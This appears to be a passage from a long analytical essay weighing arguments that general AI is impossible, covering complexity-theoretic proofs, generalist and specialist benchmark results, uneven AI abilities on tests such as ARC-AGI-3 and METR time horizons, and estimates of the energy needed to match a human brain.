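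Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in step 2. Dr Ingenia needs a method that learns from human behaviour. The puzzle's samples may have nothing to do with human behaviour, so her method could succeed at her task and fail on the puzzle, and no contradiction would follow. The proof works only if D can be any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. In that case it shows that no method can learn every such distribution, which computer scientists have known in outline since the 1980s. Human behaviour has far more structure than an arbitrary distribution of this kind. For example, a person's chess moves almost always follow the rules of chess.

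To show how much the proof would rule out, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted by what they show. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that nobody can train a program to label the photographs, which researchers did in 2012. The same reasoning would also imply that learning to tell bright images from dark ones is intractable.

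One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including some whose results no learner could predict. Guerzhoy answers that people usually need pen and paper for this, and that a learner who sees their written steps may have a much easier task. Nobody can predict messages in a code without its secret key, but that is little evidence about whether machines can learn to think. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that AGI is learnable. A valid proof either way would need a precise mathematical description of human behaviour, which nobody has.

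van Rooij and colleagues anticipate the objection that AI already seems to work. They reply that existing systems look human-like only in lenient tests, and fail to capture human behaviour "even approximately". But their theorem concerns a standard barely above chance. Language models choose the next piece of a text from tens of thousands of options, and they match what a person wrote far more often than random choice would, even after reading a passage as long as a book. Strictly speaking, no such success can refute a theorem about what happens as n grows without limit. For the same reason, the theorem does not reveal how complex a situation must be before machines fail.

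The essayist Gwern, writing with Anthropic's model Claude, parodied this kind of reasoning in *On the Impossibility of Super Rubik's Cube Solvers*. Finding the shortest solution to a scrambled cube of any size belongs to a class of problems that most computer scientists believe are intractable. The parody concludes that no machine will ever outperform people at Rubik's cubes, although machines already do. It reaches this conclusion by requiring the shortest solution from machines while letting people use any solution that works. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on what AI or people can do. That claim is too broad, since cryptographers rely on hard problems, but a limit on solving every case perfectly rarely prevents a machine from solving most cases better than a person.

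Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, adds that physical processes on Earth have already produced beings with human-level language. If no physical process could do this tractably, human existence would be an exponentially unlikely accident. This argument works well against the claim that such minds are infeasible to make by any means, but less well against van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution did not learn from recordings of human behaviour.

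Even a valid proof about human-like behaviour would not establish step 5, because a machine can surpass people at a task without resembling them. The best chess programs do not play like people, and some learned by playing against themselves instead of copying human games. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) claim more broadly that no achievable model can handle open-ended environments as human intelligence does, because both the environments and human intelligence are complex systems that such models cannot capture.

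### Generalists and specialists in practice

Experiments are needed to find out whether training a system on many tasks makes it worse at each, because mathematics does not settle the question. Learning one task can help a system with another that shares some of its structure, which researchers call transfer. It can also make the system worse at another task, which is called interference, when the tasks compete for the system's limited capacity or require opposite changes to its internal numbers.

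Alexis Conneau and colleagues at Facebook measured how languages help and interfere with one another in a single model in their 2020 paper *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale*. They trained models of the same size on different numbers of languages, then tested whether the models could tell if one sentence followed from another. Going from 7 languages to 15 helped, especially for languages with little available text. Adding more then hurt, and average accuracy fell from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. When they enlarged the model, a 30-language version caught up with the 7-language one, but a 100-language version still lagged behind. The languages did interfere with one another, but much of that interference came from holding the model's size fixed.

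Further training can also make a model lose skills it already has. OpenAI researchers reported in 2022 that GPT-3 got worse at several tests of reading comprehension and translation when they trained it to follow instructions. They greatly reduced the losses by mixing in some of the original kind of training. That remedy takes extra computation and requires developers to notice which skills are declining.

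The 2025 OpenAI paper *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* compares a specialist model with general ones. OpenAI adapted its general model o1 for a programming olympiad with extra training and hand-designed strategies for choosing which answers to submit. On the competition site Codeforces, where a higher rating is better, the general o1 was rated 1,673 and the specialist 2,214. OpenAI's next general model, o3, was rated 2,724 without the hand-designed strategies. On the 2024 olympiad problems, o3 scored about 396 points out of 600, while the specialist scored 213 under the same limit on submissions.

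These results fit both sides of the argument. Of the systems built on the same model, the specialist won by a wide margin, as Kelly would expect. The newer generalist then beat the older specialist, as the example with 2,000 units would suggest. An o3 with its own olympiad strategies might have done even better. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly accept that systems need less built-in knowledge of a subject as computing power grows, but expect a system that concentrates on the subject to keep an advantage.

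Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten broad abilities. GPT-5 scored higher on seven and lower on none, which is hard to explain if every improvement in one ability requires a loss in another. However, ten coarse scores could miss losses in narrower skills, and GPT-5 differed from GPT-4 in more than how its resources were divided.

AlphaFold, the protein-structure program, remains the standard example of what specialisation can achieve. A general system that predicted structures somewhat less accurately than AlphaFold could still do far better than any unaided biologist. To support step 5, a sceptic needs cases where generality weakens a machine so much that it performs worse than *people*, and none of these experiments provides one.

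### Many specialists in one system

Engineers can also combine specialists into one system. In a "mixture of experts" model, a small component called a router scores many sub-networks for each fragment of text and activates only the few with the highest scores. The sub-networks are trained together and seldom correspond to subjects such as law or chemistry. A router can also send each request to the most suitable of several separate models. In a team of agents, a lead agent divides up a task, assigns the pieces to other agents, some of which may have special training or tools, and combines their results.

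Such a system does nearly as well as its best part, provided it usually picks the right one. If the right specialist answers 95% of questions correctly, the wrong one answers 40%, and the router chooses correctly 98% of the time, the system's accuracy is

0.98 × 95% + 0.02 × 40% = 93.9%.

The system loses narrowly to its own specialist, but it beats a person who scores 90%.

Choosing among a great many specialists need not be difficult either. Goldblum and colleagues find that picking a model by testing the candidates on spare data costs little accuracy, even with many candidates. A standard formula shows why. If a developer tests N models on m examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every model's true error rate exceeds its measured one by no more than

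√((ln N + ln(1/δ)) / 2m).

With 10,000 examples and δ = 1%, this margin is 2.4 percentage points for a thousand models and only 3.0 for a million. The formula assumes that future questions resemble the test examples, so the margin is not guaranteed when a router faces an unfamiliar kind of problem.

Kelly could object that a collection of specialists is a class of machines, whereas he predicted that no *one* entity would do everything better than people. This objection has some force if the collection is only a list of separate programs, because many tasks need several abilities at once. For example, a negotiator has to work out the value of an offer while judging the other side's mood and remembering what they said last month. A system that sends the whole conversation to either a mathematics program or a conversation program will do this badly. Testers should include tasks that mix abilities,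 and count a collection as one system only if its parts can share information and work towards the same goal.

A system that passes such tests has as good a claim to be one entity as a person does. Kelly borrows the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's description of human minds as "societies of minds", and says that people contain several kinds of thinking, from deduction to long-term memory. If having specialised parts does not stop a person from being one thinker, it should not stop a machine either. Kelly also expects engineers to build complex societies of artificial minds, but gives no separate reason why every such society must be worse than people at some task.

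Joining specialists has drawbacks. Someone has to train and store them all, the parts must communicate, and an error in one can cause errors in the others. A combination can sometimes do what none of its parts can, as when a language model uses a file of notes to make up for a poor memory, but a router can only send tasks to specialists that already exist.

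## Why AI abilities are uneven and whether they will stay so

The general AI systems of 2026 are far above human level in some abilities and below it in others. Trade-offs do not force a general system to have such weaknesses. If the weaknesses come from something permanent about machines, Kelly's prediction could be right even though his maxim does not establish it. If they come from the way developers now train and run models, they may disappear.

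People often call such a profile "jagged". Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, introduced the idea of a jagged frontier, where AI helps workers with some tasks but makes their work worse on others that seem about as difficult. The article appeared in a journal in March 2026, but according to Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), it began as a working paper in September 2023, when generative AI had been public for less than a year.

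Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran an experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Some worked without AI, some with OpenAI's GPT-4, and some with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 small tasks about developing and selling a new product, the consultants with GPT-4 finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced results of 40% higher quality than those without it. The researchers also designed a business case that GPT-4 was meant to get wrong. It required combining a spreadsheet with notes from interviews. Of the consultants without AI, 84.5% got it right, compared with 60.0% and 70.6% in the two groups with GPT-4.

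That experiment measured people working with AI. Writers now use "jagged" mostly to describe the abilities of the AI itself. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026), citing the economist Joshua Gans, credits this usage to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), Gans stresses that users find the errors hard to predict. Suppose a model answers 90% of the questions in some field perfectly and gets half of the rest wrong, so that it is right 95% of the time. Unless users can recognise the difficult tenth and check only those answers, they must check everything or accept one error in 20.

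### Strong and weak points in late 2026

According to OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of a newer model, *GPT-6 Astra*, the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but only 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen. Very few people could solve any of those problems, while many office workers operate computers as part of their jobs. OpenAI's previous model scored 65.7% on the computer test and took nearly twice as long per task, so the weakness is shrinking.

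OpenAI reported a similar spread for its research agents, which succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing the code that serves finished models. Comparing the agents with people would require the success rates of engineers given the same jobs and time, because people may also find writing serving code harder than monitoring a training run.

Long projects are another weak point. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI's coding agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Reliability is harder to measure. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra, the next version of OpenAI's model, got a perfect score on a reasoning test, but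 that users complained of failures. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called GPT-6 Astra a genuine advance but said the key question was how robust its new abilities were. He suspected that it would have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

### A weak point that closed in eight months

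In early 2026, AI models were very bad at learning unfamiliar games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes a test of short puzzle games that no player has seen before. Each game is shown on a grid of 64 by 64 squares in up to 16 colours, with no words, numbers or familiar symbols. A player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square, and has to work out what the objects are, what the controls do and how to win. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy, and later ones combine rules from earlier levels. The designers tested each game with up to a million random moves to make sure that nobody could get past the later levels by luck.

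The score depends on how many moves a player needs. For each level, the foundation took the median number of moves among the human testers who completed it, drawn from about 500 members of the public. A score of 100% means completing every level of every game in no more moves than the median for that level. Time spent thinking between moves doesn't count, so a slow player can still do well, while pressing keys at random uses too many moves to score well.

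Human testers collectively solved every game, but OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

The table shows models' scores on a set of games that the foundation keeps mostly private. The March and July figures come from *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the September figures from *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize), and the November figures from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026).

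| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at the test's launch | March | 0.5% | Not reported |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | Not reported |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | Not reported |

Most of the rise came between July and September. In the spring, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Neither improved on the best score at launch.

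The two setups use the same model but differ in what they carry over from one move to the next. The standard setup lets the model keep notes but discards the private reasoning that led to them. OpenAI found that it also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record grew beyond 175,000 characters. The adapted setup keeps the model's reasoning between moves, and when the record gets too long, it replaces the record with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning.

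The adapted setup is closer to how people play, since human testers could remember their thoughts from one move to the next. The standard setup makes it easier to compare models from different companies, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to pass the test in that setup. With the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. The result surprised ARC Prize, which had expected that machines able to finish the games would still need much more exploration than people. ARC Prize does not consider the model an AGI, because the games always have fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike much of life.

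### What makes the profile uneven

Researchers have proposed at least five causes, and several probably act together. The simplest is that models do best at what their training data cover well. R. Thomas McCoy and colleagues tested this in their 2023 paper *Embers of Autoregression* by asking GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. The procedure is the same for every message, so anyone who has mastered it should decode them all equally well. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, similar to those it had seen in training, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one.

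*ARC-AGI-3* reports another sign of this. An earlier test in the series presented puzzles as grids of numbers, each standing for a colour. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to the colours by name and matched them to the right numbers, although nobody had told it the code. It had presumably seen such puzzles in training. The foundation concluded that a model's reasoning, unlike a person's, is tied to the subjects it knows about. GPT-6 Astra's success with unfamiliar games six months later is evidence against a strict version of that view. However, the foundation had published 25 other games for developers to practise on, so they already knew the format.

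A second proposed cause is that some answers are easier to check than others. Developers improve a model's reasoning by having it generate many solutions to problems and adjusting it to make the successful ones more likely. If a program can check the answers, developers can train the model on millions of problems without people marking the solutions. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this method raised one model's score on a mathematics competition for American secondary-school students from 15.6% to 71.0%. Nobody can check as easily whether a novel is moving or a business strategy is wise. Marcus therefore expected GPT-6 Astra to do best on tasks whose answers can be verified.

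This explanation fits the strength in mathematics better than it fits OpenAI's figures for research tasks. The code that serves a model should be easier to check than most work because engineers can run and time it, yet agents succeed at only a quarter of these jobs. Either the tests are too slow or expensive for large-scale practice, or something else holds the agents back.

### Memory, examples and priorities

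Another possible cause of the unevenness is that models normally don't keep learning after training, because their internal numbers stay fixed. A model can use new information while it is in the text being processed, but loses it afterwards unless the surrounding software has saved a record. This is why GPT-5 scored zero for long-term memory storage on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. A model working in an office would have to be reminded of procedures that an employee learned months ago and still remembers.

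The two ARC-AGI-3 setups provide unusually clean evidence that memory matters, because they change what the model can remember without changing the model. On the public games, retaining GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning and summarising old records raised its score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to a sixth. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra at six settings that control how much it reasons before acting. Its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% in the standard setup and from 96.7% to 99.9% in the adapted one, so extra reasoning made little difference when the model could remember its conclusions.

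Agents can also use saved notes as memory. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes an agent that plays the games by testing guesses about the rules. It saves confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful code to files, which it can reread after its working text has filled up. The agent scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard in nine hours on a single graphics processor, without training on the test games. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened and use it to plan. Their system scored about 99% on the public games with models available in July, although it replayed the harder games with a stronger model and kept the better result.

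These agents had to remember things for the length of a game, which most people finish within 20 minutes. A job may require a worker to use lessons from several years, including some that the worker never put into words. ARC-AGI-3 cannot show whether longer files and better search would be enough for a machine to do the same, or whether developers would have to find a way to keep updating a model's internal numbers without damaging what it has already learned.

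Models also need far more examples than people do, which researchers call low sample efficiency. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion fragments of text, or roughly 11 trillion words. A child has encountered at most about 100 million words by the age of 13, according to the organisers of the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train models on less text. Llama 3 therefore received around 100,000 times as many. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the model, because children also learn from seeing and touching things, evolution has prepared their brains for learning, and Llama 3 learned about far more subjects than any child. Still, models that need many examples will be weak where few exist, such as in the unwritten habits of one company or the early days of a new science.

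A model that needs many examples to train can still learn quickly once trained. GPT-6 Astra, for example, picked up the rules of a new game in fewer moves than a typical person. Its long training seems to have taught it how to learn some kinds of things quickly.

Finally, developers choose which abilities to improve. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that companies will first automate work for which they can assemble the data and staff and expect a profit. Programming meets both conditions, and developers buy the results themselves. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (2026) points out that researchers' attention is also uneven, and asks how much of it goes to social, cultural and moral abilities. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation* (2026) models the effect mathematically as a fixed amount of training effort divided unevenly among abilities.

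In 2024 the blogger Dynomight had a range of language models play chess against a weak setting of the program Stockfish. All lost badly except an older OpenAI model, which won its games. A year earlier, OpenAI researchers had mentioned that the company included games by strong players in GPT-4's training data. If it did the same for the older model, that choice would explain the result, but outsiders cannot confirm that it did.

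A gap in one skill can produce gaps in others that depend on it. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* examines this in a simple task whose every step is known. A small neural network was trained to predict from a board of numbers what kind of board would come next. The right prediction depended on one of five sums on the current board and on a hidden state carried over from earlier boards. In learning to predict, the network also learned to calculate the sums, but unevenly, and its weaknesses in calculating them accounted for some of its bad predictions. In a large model, one hidden weakness could cause failures that look unrelated, and fixing it could remove several of them at once.

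None of these causes sets a permanent limit below human level. Developers can collect more data, build better ways to check answers, save better records and change their priorities. Low sample efficiency may be the hardest to fix, because removing it altogether would take a better learning method, and nobody knows how difficult that is to find.

### How fast the length of tasks is growing

Scores on a single test are of little use for tracking long-term trends, because they cannot rise above 100%. METR, an evaluation group, uses a measure with no upper limit, called the time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Thomas Kwa, Ben West and colleagues at METR introduced the measure in March 2025 in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, which mostly used programming tasks. The horizon had grown from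 about two seconds for OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 to about an hour for the best model of early 2025, doubling roughly every seven months. In January 2026 METR revised the method and found that the horizon had doubled about every four months since 2023.

In 2017, Kelly denied that AI was getting smarter exponentially. He wrote that the experts he had asked knew of no measure of intelligence that could show such growth, and did not think it was happening. There is still no agreed measure of intelligence as a whole, but the time horizon measures what AI can do, and it has grown exponentially for years. Kelly could reply that spending on computation grew exponentially over the same period, so each doubling cost more than the last. That would call into question whether the growth is affordable, but not whether it happened.

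In July 2025, METR also checked whether the trend held outside programming by estimating time horizons from tests in several other fields, including competition mathematics, science questions, operating a computer by sight and driving a car. In mathematics, science and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly one to several hours, which were doubling every two to six months. Their horizons for operating a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast. Self-driving horizons grew most slowly, doubling about every 20 months. These estimates are rough because several of the tests did not record how long people took. They suggest that the level of AI ability varies greatly between fields, while the rate of improvement varies less but still noticeably.

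OpenAI's figures for research tasks allow a check on more recent progress. Suppose an agent is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Its chance of completing a task of length t is then

2<sup>−t/h</sup>,

where h is its time horizon. The philosopher Toby Ord found in 2025 that METR's results fit this pattern fairly well. Between March and October 2026, the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Using the formula, both increases mean that h grew by a factor of 1.9, which amounts to a doubling in about seven and a half months. Researchers choose which tasks to give the agents, so part of the change may come from their choices.

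The same formula shows why agents are highly reliable only on tasks much shorter than their time horizons. An agent with a time horizon of four hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 77 minutes, but 99% of the time only on tasks of about three and a half minutes. An employer who needs work to be right nearly every time will find such an agent much less useful than its horizon suggests.

### Whether the lowest score will pass the human level

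New weaknesses may keep appearing as old ones are fixed. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect even the most capable systems to fail sometimes at tasks that look obvious, because their abilities differ from the human pattern. They add that such failures would not prove that the systems lack general intelligence. People also have blind spots, such as a very small working memory and slow arithmetic, and an AI could find human mistakes just as strange.

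The game of Go provides some of the best evidence for this forecast. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, which plays far better than any person. Their program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, although it was poor at ordinary Go and lost to amateurs. It won by surrounding stones in a way that KataGo misjudged, and human players learned to beat KataGo with the same method. In 2024 researchers tested three ways to defend Go programs against such attacks, and newly trained attackers beat all three. KataGo still beats people in almost all ordinary games, but its high average performance did not remove a weakness that people could exploit, and defending against one weakness left others.

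The ARC tests give the forecast less support than they seem to, because the foundation has replaced each version that AI systems mastered with one that they found hard. Each new version will therefore begin with people ahead, however few weaknesses are left to find. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes the tasks as hard for AI yet easy for humans. Two people scored 97% and 98% on the private tasks of the first version, and at least two untrained testers solved each task in the second. How long each version lasted is more informative. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on the first version, which appeared in 2019, stayed below 20% until 2024. The second came out in March 2025. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%, and the best in 2026 scored 91%. The third lasted about six months before GPT-6 Astra nearly completed it.

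Three versions are too few to establish a trend, and developers pay more attention to the tests now than they did in 2019. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to launch a fourth version in early 2027 and will use tasks that require new ideas. Most people may find such tasks hard too, in which case the fourth version could show that AI falls short of the best human inventors, but not that it lacks an ability that ordinary people have.

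The opposite forecast is that the lowest score will eventually pass human level too. This could happen while the profile stays uneven. Suppose human level is 100 on every ability, and an AI's scores all double every year from different starting points. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| Ability | Now | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 400 | 1,600 | 6,400 | 12,800 |
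| Programming | 200 | 800 | 3,200 | 6,400 |
| Operating a computer | 50 | 200 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Learning on the job | 5 | 20 | 80 | 160 |

The best score is always 80 times the worst, so the profile stays as uneven as it was. People are still better at learning on the job after four years, but after five they are no longer better at anything. In general, an ability that starts at a score of s reaches the human level of 100 after log<sub>2</sub>(100/s) doublings, which is 4.3 for a starting score of 5. If horizons for operating a computer are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for programming, as in METR's comparison, they are five to seven doublings behind. At four months per doubling, computer use would reach today's level in programming in about two years.

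The forecast would fail if even one ability stopped improving before it reached 100. If learning on the job levelled off at 80, people would always be better at it. Slower growth would only delay the result. At the pace METR found for self-driving, an ability that started at 5 would reach human level in about seven years instead of a little over four.

Finding new weaknesses does not by itself change the outcome either. If an ability that nobody has tested is at 5 today and grows like the others, it will be at 160 when someone tests it in five years, and the tester will find no human advantage. But if abilities improve only when developers work on them, the untested one will still be at 5. The two forecasts differ mainly on whether neglected abilities improve along with the rest. The evidence is mixed, since GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 in most broad abilities but made no progress on long-term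 memory.

Every ability could also stop improving at once, before the weakest had caught up, if the next few doublings needed more energy or money than anyone could supply.

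## The energy use of brains and machines

People who say that AI needs too much energy may mean the power a machine draws while it runs, the energy it uses to finish a task, or the energy its developers spend on training it. Suppose a person with a 20-watt brain takes an hour to write a report, and a 1,000-watt machine writes an equally good one in 30 seconds. The machine draws 50 times as much power as the brain, but it uses 8.3 watt-hours on the report, while the brain uses 20. If the energy for training is divided among the reports, however, the machine could use more energy per report than the brain if it writes only a few. A fair comparison would then have to include the energy in the food the person ate while growing up.

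### The Erasi equation

Stiefel and Coggan's argument is about power. Their Erasi equation multiplies four numbers:

E = E<sub>brain</sub> × f × G × s.

E<sub>brain</sub> is the power of one human brain, which they put at 12 watts. The factor f is how many times more power chips need than a brain does for the same computation, and they set it at 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>, or 27 trillion. G is the number of people whose combined intelligence the machine must exceed, 8 billion, and s is the margin by which it must exceed them, 3. The result is

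12 × (2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>) × (8 × 10<sup>9</sup>) × 3 ≈ 7.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> watts,

or about 2% of the total output of the sun. If the machine has to exceed only one person, G is 1 and the result is about 10<sup>15</sup> watts, roughly 800 times what all the power stations in the United States could generate in 2022. Stiefel and Coggan compare their equation to the Drake equation, which estimates the number of civilisations in the galaxy, and they invite readers to substitute their own values.

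Stiefel and Coggan chose a margin of 3 because a chimpanzee's brain is about a third of the size of a human one. Size is a poor guide to intelligence, since an elephant's brain weighs more than three times as much as a person's. But the margin matters much less than f, which comes from a simulation of mouse cortex by the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland. The simulation modeled 10 million neurons, with details of molecules, cells and circuits. It drew 270 kilowatts and took more than eight hours to simulate one second of activity, about 30,000 times slower than a real brain. Stiefel and Coggan scale it up as follows.

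1. A whole mouse brain has ten times as many neurons, so simulating it would take 2.7 megawatts (million watts).
2. A human brain has a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse brain, so simulating it would take 2.7 gigawatts (billion watts).
3. They divide this by the brain's 12 watts and give the ratio as 9 × 10<sup>8</sup>.
4. They multiply by 30,000, to make the simulation keep up with a real brain, and get 2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>.

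The division in step 3 is wrong. Dividing 2.7 billion by 12 gives 2.25 × 10<sup>8</sup>, a quarter of the stated ratio. With the right ratio, f is 6.75 × 10<sup>12</sup>, and exceeding one person takes 2.4 × 10<sup>14</sup> watts, still about 200 times the generating capacity of the United States. The answer remains this large because f measures the energy needed to simulate a brain's cells in fine detail, which language models do not do.

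Stiefel and Coggan agree that a machine need not copy the brain's structure. They allow that leaving out biological detail might make it a thousand times more efficient, but they write that this would reduce the energy problem without solving it. Yet if f is a thousand times smaller and their other values stay the same, exceeding one person takes 0.97 trillion watts, slightly less than the United States can generate. With the division corrected, it takes about a fifth of that capacity, which is still an enormous amount of power but not an impossible one.

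Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, repeat that mimicking the human brain would take far more energy than the United States produces, although the Blue Brain Project has since disbanded. They add that the brain's exact efficiency may remain unknown until researchers establish a biological equivalent of the FLOP. This is a problem for the equation because f compares the power that chips and brains need for the same computation, and without a common unit nobody can tell whether two computations are the same size.

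### Whether equal intelligence needs equal computation

The equation is based on the assumption that a machine can match human intelligence only by doing computations of the same complexity at the same rate. Stiefel and Coggan defend this by analogy with a car and an ox, which are very different but must do the same amount of work to pull a cart a given distance. They therefore reject the idea that a very clever program could be a shortcut to intelligence.

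Unlike the work of pulling a cart, the amount of computation in an intellectual task depends on the method. To add up the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, someone can add them one after another, which takes 999 additions, or use the formula n(n + 1)/2, which takes one addition, one multiplication and one division. Both methods give 500,500.

In *What, Me Worry?*, the physicist Krauss (2015) had earlier estimated that a computer with the storage and processing capability of the human mind would need more than 10 trillion watts, within a factor of two of humanity's total power use. The brain needs about 10 watts. Closing this gap of 10<sup>12</sup> would take 40 doublings of efficiency (2<sup>40</sup> ≈ 1.1 × 10<sup>12</sup>), or 120 years at three years per doubling. Krauss could imagine no other obstacle in principle to a truly self-aware machine.

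The Oxford researcher Sandberg (2016), in *Energetics of the Brain and AI*, replied that Krauss's figure implies a brain that does about 4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, while one collection of published estimates had a median of 10<sup>18</sup>. He complained that a writer can get any energy figure he wants by assuming a number of operations. Simpler models can also greatly reduce the computation needed. One standard model of a neuron takes 1,200 FLOP to simulate a millisecond of activity, while a simpler one by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich takes 13 and may be enough to get the right behaviour.

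Sandberg's main objection is that a machine need not do a task the way a brain does. A computer can sort a list of a thousand items in microseconds, while a person needs about an hour. In that hour, a 20-watt brain uses 72,000 joules. A 100-watt processor that takes 100 microseconds uses a hundredth of a joule, about seven million times less. If engineers estimated the energy needed to sort the list from the energy needed to simulate a person's neurons during the task, their estimate would be too high by an even larger factor.

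Sorting is easy for machines because programmers know very efficient methods. Nobody knows such a method for judging a stranger's character, and the brain's way may be close to the best. Sandberg accepts that other systems might need far less energy than the brain for the same mental tasks, or far more. His reply removes the reason for thinking that f is in the trillions but does not establish its true value.

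AI's current abilities are further evidence against such large values. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that AI computing drew tens of gigawatts worldwide in mid-2026. If it drew 30 gigawatts and the corrected f were right, all the world's AI systems combined would equal about 1/2,700 of one human mind. Yet these systems prove new theorems, and GPT-6 Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than a typical person.

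Stiefel and Coggan could answer that they do not count success in limited domains, such as writing text or solving a maze, as evidence of human-level intelligence. That answer becomes less convincing as the number of domains grows. If a machine scored higher than people on every dimension of ability while doing much less computation than a brain, it would surpass people even if it did not meet Stiefel and Coggan's definition of equal intelligence.

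### Whether the material matters

Kelly's objection to silicon minds involves time as well as money. In his essay on his blog, The Technium, he takes the Church–Turing thesis to mean that all computers are equivalent if they have unlimited memory and time. Since real computers have neither, he concludes that systems built from very different materials cannot be equivalent in real time. This is why he thinks very human-like thought needs something like living tissue.

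But two systems can also fail to be equivalent because the new one is faster. Although a chip simulates the chemistry of a neuron very slowly, it sorts a list almost instantly. Kelly himself thinks AI's chief asset is that it thinks differently from people. His argument suggests that silicon minds will be strange, but it gives no reason to expect them to be worse than people at any particular task.

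In *Neuromorphic Computing and Practical Medium Dependence*, the philosopher Chirimuuta (2026) makes a more precise version of the argument. She calls a system practically medium independent if a formal description that accounts for all its known capacities can feasibly run in a fundamentally different material. She thinks the brain probably isn't, because evolution had to economise, and the most efficient way to carry information is to exploit whatever properties a material already has.

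Chirimuuta gives the example of signalling with an arm. If only "up" and "down" count, the arm carries one bit. If its angle counts too, a viewer who can distinguish 16 angles receives four bits. The second code makes better use of the arm but is harder to transfer to another object. She argues that, similarly, if the brain's chemical details made no difference to its thinking, their capacity to carry information would go to waste. Reproducing all those details in silicon would be prohibitively expensive, so she expects no human-like AGI without dramatic breakthroughs in bioengineering or new kinds of inorganic computing.

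This may well explain how the brain runs on so little power, but it is less convincing as a limit on machines. Four arms that can only point up or down also carry four bits, so giving up the angles quadruples the resources the signal needs but does not make them prohibitive. How much energy silicon would need to do the brain's work depends on how many of the brain's chemical details matter, which Chirimuuta says is an open question in neuroscience. She also requires a substitute to reproduce all the brain's capacities, which a machine need not do to outperform people.

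### What the brain proves

Chiel and colleagues and Sandberg both estimate that the human brain uses about 20 watts, somewhat more than the 12 in the Erasi equation. Either figure shows that physics allows a general intelligence to run on very little power. *But won't we run out of data*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, makes the same point about the whole body, which uses 60 to 80 watts at rest and about 100 on average, including physical activity.

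The human brain shows that intelligence does not in itself require a power station. Kelly, Chirimuuta, and Stiefel and Coggan can all accept this, because they doubt only that silicon can match living tissue. But the brain's existence does not show which materials will work or how long engineers will need to match it.

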